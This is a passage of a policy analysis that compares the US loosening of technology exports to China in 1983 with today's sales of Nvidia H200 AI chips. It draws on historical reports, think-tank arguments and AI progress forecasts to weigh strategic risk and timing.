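Their findings apply only indirectly to the 1983 opening, because they concern technology that the West tried to deny to the Soviet Union, not technology that it chose to sell to China. One finding supports the opening's critics' case. If the Soviet Union gained little from Western technology because it absorbed it badly, selling to a country that absorbs it well is more dangerous, and Lind and Mastanduno consider Chinese firms very good at absorbing it. The lesson about alliances applies more directly. The allies disliked Washington's use of CoCom for its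 own diplomacy, which included favouring China to press Moscow.

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, worries more about the damage to American industry. After the Soviets used imported machine tools to make the quieter propellers, Washington tightened its controls on those tools. Lewis says this drove American toolmakers out of business and left the country dependent on foreign suppliers, including China. The example would be alarming if the controls were the main cause, but he gives no figures and does not separate their effect from that of foreign competition or the high dollar.

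The evidence on satellites is better. Lind and Mastanduno report that American firms' share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005, as foreign makers replaced American parts to escape US rules. Lewis adds other cases:

- American makers of encryption software were losing ground to foreign rivals until Washington lifted its restrictions in 1999, after which they took the lead.
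- Turkey built its own drone industry after the United States refused to sell it drones.
- In the 1990s, limits on exports of fast computer chips failed because ordinary chips soon passed the threshold and buyers could combine slower ones.

In each case, someone else could make an adequate substitute. Lewis concedes that controls have worked better for military jet-engine components, where they protected both the parts and the knowledge of how to make them.

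This criticism of controls is not a case for selling China advanced chips. In *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Mastanduno said that controls were worth the effort if governments kept the control list short, though they could contribute only modestly to staying ahead. Lind added that the United States had to use the time it gained to invest at home. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026) likewise recommends combining targeted restrictions with domestic investment.

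Lind and Mastanduno also object to trading away export controls. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell China its H20 chip, reportedly in return for easier access to critical minerals. They think such deals undermine the aim of limiting a rival's military power.

### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

Supporters of AI chip sales go further and argue that denial helps Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, published in December 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, explains how sales could slow the Chinese chipmakers down. Developers write software for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei, the leading Chinese competitor, uses a different one called CANN. Switching is slow and expensive, so Chinese developers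 who can buy Nvidia chips have a reason to stay with CUDA, while those who have moved to Huawei may never return.

Sales also divert money from Chinese chipmakers to Nvidia, which can spend it on developing better chips. ITIF therefore supported the H200 decision but opposed the government's 25 percent share. It warned against dismissing Huawei for its weaker individual chips. Huawei connects 384 of them in one system to compete with Nvidia's 72-chip system.

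Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) made a similar argument about the H20. It recommended selling China highly capable chips but not the best ones, so that Chinese companies would have less incentive to develop their own. It also argued that if Huawei's AI chips became nearly as good as American ones, buyers in other countries, where many people already use Huawei phones and other devices, might choose Huawei for their data centres too.

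Opponents can reply that Beijing wants Chinese chips whether or not it can buy American ones. ITIF reports that in September 2025, the month after Washington allowed H20 sales, the Chinese government banned Chinese firms from buying Nvidia products. In 2026 it held back imports of the H200. Brookings acknowledges that Huawei was already investing in AI chips, and claims only that scarcity would make it invest more. China was also pursuing its own advanced technology long before the chip controls. Deng launched the 863 Program while the United States was making its technology easier to buy.

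Still, a government can be determined to replace foreign chips even if its companies would rather keep using them. The dispute depends on how much faster Chinese chipmakers improve when their customers cannot buy from Nvidia, which neither ITIF nor Brookings estimates. ITIF also argues that China has surplus computing capacity and does not need the H200, which fits awkwardly with its claim that Chinese companies badly want the chip.

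Beijing's import restrictions suggest that it sees dependence on Nvidia as a real danger, as ITIF's argument implies. But the restrictions also keep American sales from creating much of that dependence. ITIF wants American negotiators to press for access to the Chinese market, which would require Beijing to relax its drive for self-reliance.

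## What the exports did for China, and whether AI chips are comparable

Chinese factories and institutes bought a lot of foreign equipment in the 1980s but struggled to use it. This weakens the claim that the 1983 opening built China's later strength, but does not disprove it, because people can learn from equipment even if they use it badly at first.

### What China did with the imports

A 1987 CIA memorandum for senior US officials, *China: Reassessing the Role of Foreign Technology*, cited Chinese reports that only a fraction of imported equipment was being used effectively, even in priority fields such as computers and microelectronics. Factories lacked technicians, energy and spare parts, and most import budgets left nothing for maintenance or further training. The Office of Technology Assessment also found that some imported computers sat idle because their owners lacked expertise or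 reliable electricity. The CIA expected China's use of foreign technology to improve gradually.

Chipmaking went no better. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey 2019) reports that state-owned factories had imported 24 second-hand chip production lines by 1985, at a cost of about $480 million. Only one factory, No. 742 in Wuxi, met its production targets. An American researcher who visited a Shanghai factory in the mid-1980s found it making chips that were 10 to 15 years out of date. As few as 20 to 40 percent of the chips on a wafer worked, compared with a good yield of about 90 percent for mature chips today. One reason was that state laboratories did the research and separate factories did the manufacturing, so new designs seldom reached production. These figures cover imports from all countries, so they indicate how well China could use such equipment but don't isolate the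 effect of American sales.

In a Hoover History Lab study, *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) trace failures like these to how a country organises its research and industry. They drew lessons from American controls on the Soviet Union, using archives, government reports and later scholarship, and then compared how the Soviet Union, China and the United States turned imported technology into new products. They did not measure the effect of any particular export.

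Like Lind and Mastanduno, they found that the Soviet Union lagged mainly for domestic reasons. It often acquired finished products without the know-how to make or maintain them, and its secretive state laboratories shared little with industry. China was better at using and reproducing imported technology. An American economist wrote in 1975 that Chinese industry spread new techniques effectively from advanced factories to backward ones. But a Chinese report that the US embassy analysed in 1996 still described poor organisation, badly paid scientists and military secrecy that kept technology out of civilian industry. Between 1991 and 2002, 95 percent of China's spending on technology imports went on hardware, and very little on licences to use the technology itself.

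Levin and colleagues conclude that export controls work only in a "narrow window", when a country can absorb a technology but cannot yet develop it for itself. Before then, the country gains little from buying the technology, so refusing to sell it changes little. Afterwards, the country does not need to buy it. A country can be at different stages in different industries.

By this reasoning, much of China's electronics industry in 1983 was probably near the bottom of the window, where neither selling nor refusing would have made a large difference. But the study's evidence on Chinese absorption comes from 1975 and from the 1990s onwards, so it does not directly show how well China absorbed the exports of 1983–89. By its own account, the study also relied heavily on American assessments, which were biased and incomplete. The doubts it raises about China's ability to innovate already look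 too strong for AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) cites GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that was similar to American models at coding and relied entirely on Chinese chips.

China's main advances in computers and chips came after the 1980s. McMillion, in *China's Very Rapid Technological, Industrial and Economic Emergence*, calls the country's computer production in 1990 "inconsequential" and says the drive to expand it began with a five-year plan that started around 1990. The government then put money into a few large chip companies and paired them with foreign partners. The first of these efforts, Project 908, took eight years to go from plan to production, and its chips were out of date when they reached the market. SMIC, now China's largest and most advanced chipmaker, began volume production only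 in 2002. It had a Taiwanese founder who had worked at Texas Instruments, generous tax breaks, foreign partners, and engineers recruited from the United States, Taiwan and Singapore.

American controls were also much looser by then. *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, part of a House Select Committee report published in 1999, describes a dramatic easing from early 1994 that covered computers, chips and chipmaking equipment. Anyone who blames the 1983 rules for China's present chip industry therefore has to separate their effect from the effect of this later, larger change.

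Factory No. 742 trained many of China's first chip experts, and the government later chose its operator for Project 908. In 1987 about 17,000 Chinese students and scholars were at American universities, most of them in science or engineering. The Office of Technology Assessment considered such study one of the most effective forms of technology transfer. But the students came through universities, not the export licences that Washington eased in 1983. If American help in the 1980s had a large lasting effect, it probably came more from training people than from selling machines.

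### Military benefits and the satellite launches

The Office of Technology Assessment found little evidence in 1987 that imported dual-use technology had played a significant part in China's military modernisation. Britain had helped China's military directly by giving it the technology for the Spey jet engine, but the Chinese factory never managed to make the engine successfully. American firms often sold China spectrum analysers, which can help identify a submarine by its sound. The office thought these would improve China's anti-submarine equipment somewhat, but that Chinese engineers would find them extremely difficult to copy.

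By the late 1990s opinion had shifted. In a 1998 report on China's military imports, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, said that experts considered dual-use goods an important source of high technology for the Chinese military.

The best-known dispute over military benefits concerns American satellites that China launched on its own Long March rockets. Space rockets and ballistic missiles share much of their technology, so anything that made the launches more reliable could also help China's missile force. The Cox Report, produced by a House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, found that two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, had helped Chinese engineers investigate launch failures without the necessary licences, and that this had made Chinese rockets more reliable. GAO's *Export Controls* (1995) had already warned that weak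 controls and monitoring left the United States with no guarantee that missile-related technology exported for satellite projects would stay out of military use.

In *H200*, Lewis agrees that China used the launches to improve its rockets but thinks the United States gained too. China let dozens of American experts inspect its rockets and monitor its launches, which gave the United States useful intelligence, and American satellite makers got business. After Washington blocked the exports, China kept developing the Long March, which became one of the world's most successful rockets.

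The two accounts agree that Chinese rockets improved but differ over whether the United States got enough in return. Lewis does not show how valuable the intelligence was, which would be hard to do from public sources. GAO warned that safeguards were weak but did not establish that China had diverted the technology. China also had a working rocket programme before the disputed launches. In February 1986, it used a Long March 3 to put a Chinese-designed communications satellite into geosynchronous orbit.

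The launches are weak evidence about the 1983 rules. Communications satellites were then on the Munitions List, which the State Department administered separately from Commerce's dual-use controls. The disputed help came in the 1990s, under presidential waivers of the sanctions that followed Tiananmen. The episode is better evidence about contact between engineers than about equipment sales, because advice on why its rockets had failed helped China most.

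### What Washington could take back

On 5 June 1989, the day after the Tiananmen killings, President George H. W. Bush suspended the government's arms programmes with China. The Department of Defense's *Update on China FMS Suspension* (1989), a secret memorandum from that August, describes plans to send a team to China to persuade the Chinese to make a payment by 1 September so that the programmes would not have to end.

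In February 1990 Congress wrote the arms embargo into law. The law stopped export licences for weapons and other military equipment, and for American satellites that China would launch, but let the president waive the ban in the national interest. In December 1992 Bush used the waiver to close out four suspended programmes. China received $36.3 million of equipment, including four torpedoes and electronics for its F-8 fighters. Between 1990 and April 1998 the State Department also approved about $313 million in commercial exports of military-list items to China, of which $237 million was for satellites and related equipment.

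The embargo did not cover dual-use goods, the subject of the 1983 rules. For those goods, the general loosening after the Cold War soon outweighed the pause that followed Tiananmen. From 1995, American firms could sell computers of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second to civilian buyers in China without a licence. Licence applications to the Commerce Department for exports to all countries fell from 97,902 in fiscal year 1988 to 11,472 in 1997.

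Washington had the legal power to tighten dual-use controls in 1989 but used little of it. Most of what China bought in the 1990s resulted from new American decisions, so the 1983 decision did not commit Washington to those sales. Critics of the opening can still fairly say that trade is hard to cut back once companies depend on it.

How far a government can reverse a sale depends on whether the buyer still needs the seller afterwards. Before the sanctions began, China had already received two artillery-locating radars and the main equipment for a munitions plant, and the United States could not take back the equipment or what Chinese engineers had learned. Factories that depended on imported parts were easier to stop. American Motors' joint venture in Beijing shut for two months in the mid-1980s because China was short of the foreign currency to buy American parts, and an export ban on the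 parts could have had the same effect.

### How AI chips differ from the goods of 1983

An AI chip is easier for China to use today than a mainframe or a chip production line was in 1985. China now has experienced AI developers, large data centres and plenty of electricity, so the shortages that left imported computers idle would not keep it from using H200s. Galeev and Sastry add in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that China has recruited specialists from companies such as TSMC and ASML, which the Soviet Union could not have done on that scale. But they say Chinese companies and local governments have wasted some AI chips by stockpiling them inefficiently. Soviet ministries were also wasteful, sometimes competing for the same smuggled computer.

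China is a much stronger rival now than in 1983, and the US and China no longer have a common enemy to justify US help. Selling AI chips to China therefore carries a greater strategic risk than most of the sales that the 1983 rules made easier.

Foreign availability has changed in a way that helps both sides of the argument. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) shows that Japan, Britain and France were competing for the Chinese computer market well before 1983. In the 1970s, Fujitsu and Hitachi made mainframes as sophisticated as IBM's. By March 1975, the CoCom allies had dropped 41 of the 42 items on which they treated China more strictly than the Soviet Union, leaving only computers.

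China cannot replace American AI chips from a third country as easily as it could replace American computers in the 1980s. Levin and colleagues note that makers of almost every advanced chip use American equipment, software or inspection tools. In 2020 the US government used this dependence to bar manufacturers anywhere in the world from supplying Huawei with chips made with American technology. Enforcement is imperfect, and Galeev and Sastry report that TSMC may have made millions of restricted AI chips for Huawei anyway. Still, an American refusal probably hurts China more today than it did in 1983. But the business American firms lose today is more likely to go to Huawei, whereas in the 1980s lost computer orders usually went to Japanese or European allies.

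Quantity also matters more for AI chips than it did for computers in 1983. The 1983 rules were based mainly on each computer's performance, but the H200 policy limits volume as well because AI developers can combine chips. According to Brookings, it caps exports to China at 50 percent of the amount sold to American customers. Actual sales have been far smaller. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's licensed sales to China were about 2 percent of its revenue. Xinhua reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*.

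VerWey wrote in 2019 that Chinese companies supplied less than 5 percent of the world market for chips of all kinds and were at least two generations behind. American companies earned 47 percent of global chip revenue in 2021, according to Levin and colleagues. These figures are several years old and do not separate out AI chips, so they cannot show how much of its current demand China could meet without Nvidia.

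An AI chip also benefits its buyer for less time than a factory does. It supplies computing power until it wears out or newer chips make it uneconomic, and using it does not teach the buyer to make another. The models that Chinese companies train on it, and the experience they gain, can outlast it. But a ban on further sales would gradually reduce China's supply of American computing power, whereas a ban would not have reduced the manufacturing skills that Washington helped China acquire in the 1980s.

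Chipmaking machines resemble the most lasting exports of 1983 more closely than AI chips do, because a company that learns to run them well can make chips for years. The poor results of the 1980s are little reassurance, because China's engineers are far more capable now. If 1983 is a warning, it applies at least as much to sales of chipmaking machines as to sales of the H200.

### Why timing matters

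According to the argument about recursive self-improvement, the value of delaying China depends on what happens during the delay. If controls keep Chinese AI 18 months behind and AI improves gradually, the United States gains only a temporary advantage. If AI takes over most AI research within those 18 months, the gap might grow until China could not close it.

Brookings bases its case for looser controls on this distinction. It takes up a question that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman asked in a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, which was whether AI would accelerate toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, or plateau for a long time. They argued that if superintelligence is achievable, rivals will find it hard to copy quickly, and Washington should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply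 chain. Brookings answered that AI progress seemed to have stalled, in which case strict controls would bring little lasting advantage and would shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market.

The logic is sound, but the claim about a plateau is out of date. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had been more optimistic than most and had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September.

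Forecasters still disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts. In its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would cause explosive progress and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

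If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, H200s sold in 2026 would still be in use during the most important years, so their eventual obsolescence would matter little. If Erdil's median forecast is right, they would be obsolete long before full automation, and the effect of sales on the Chinese chip industry would matter more. Chipmaking machines would add less to China's AI than finished chips by 2027 but more by 2040, because they take time to install and master. China needed 17 years to get from the 24 imported lines of 1985 to SMIC's first volume production, though it would move faster today.

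A short timeline strengthens the case for controls only if a lead in chips produces a lead in AI that others cannot quickly copy. So far, Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best American models sold to the public. Supporters of controls can argue that the gap would be even smaller if China had more chips. They can also argue that it could widen once AI does much of the research, because the country with more compute could run more AI researchers at once.
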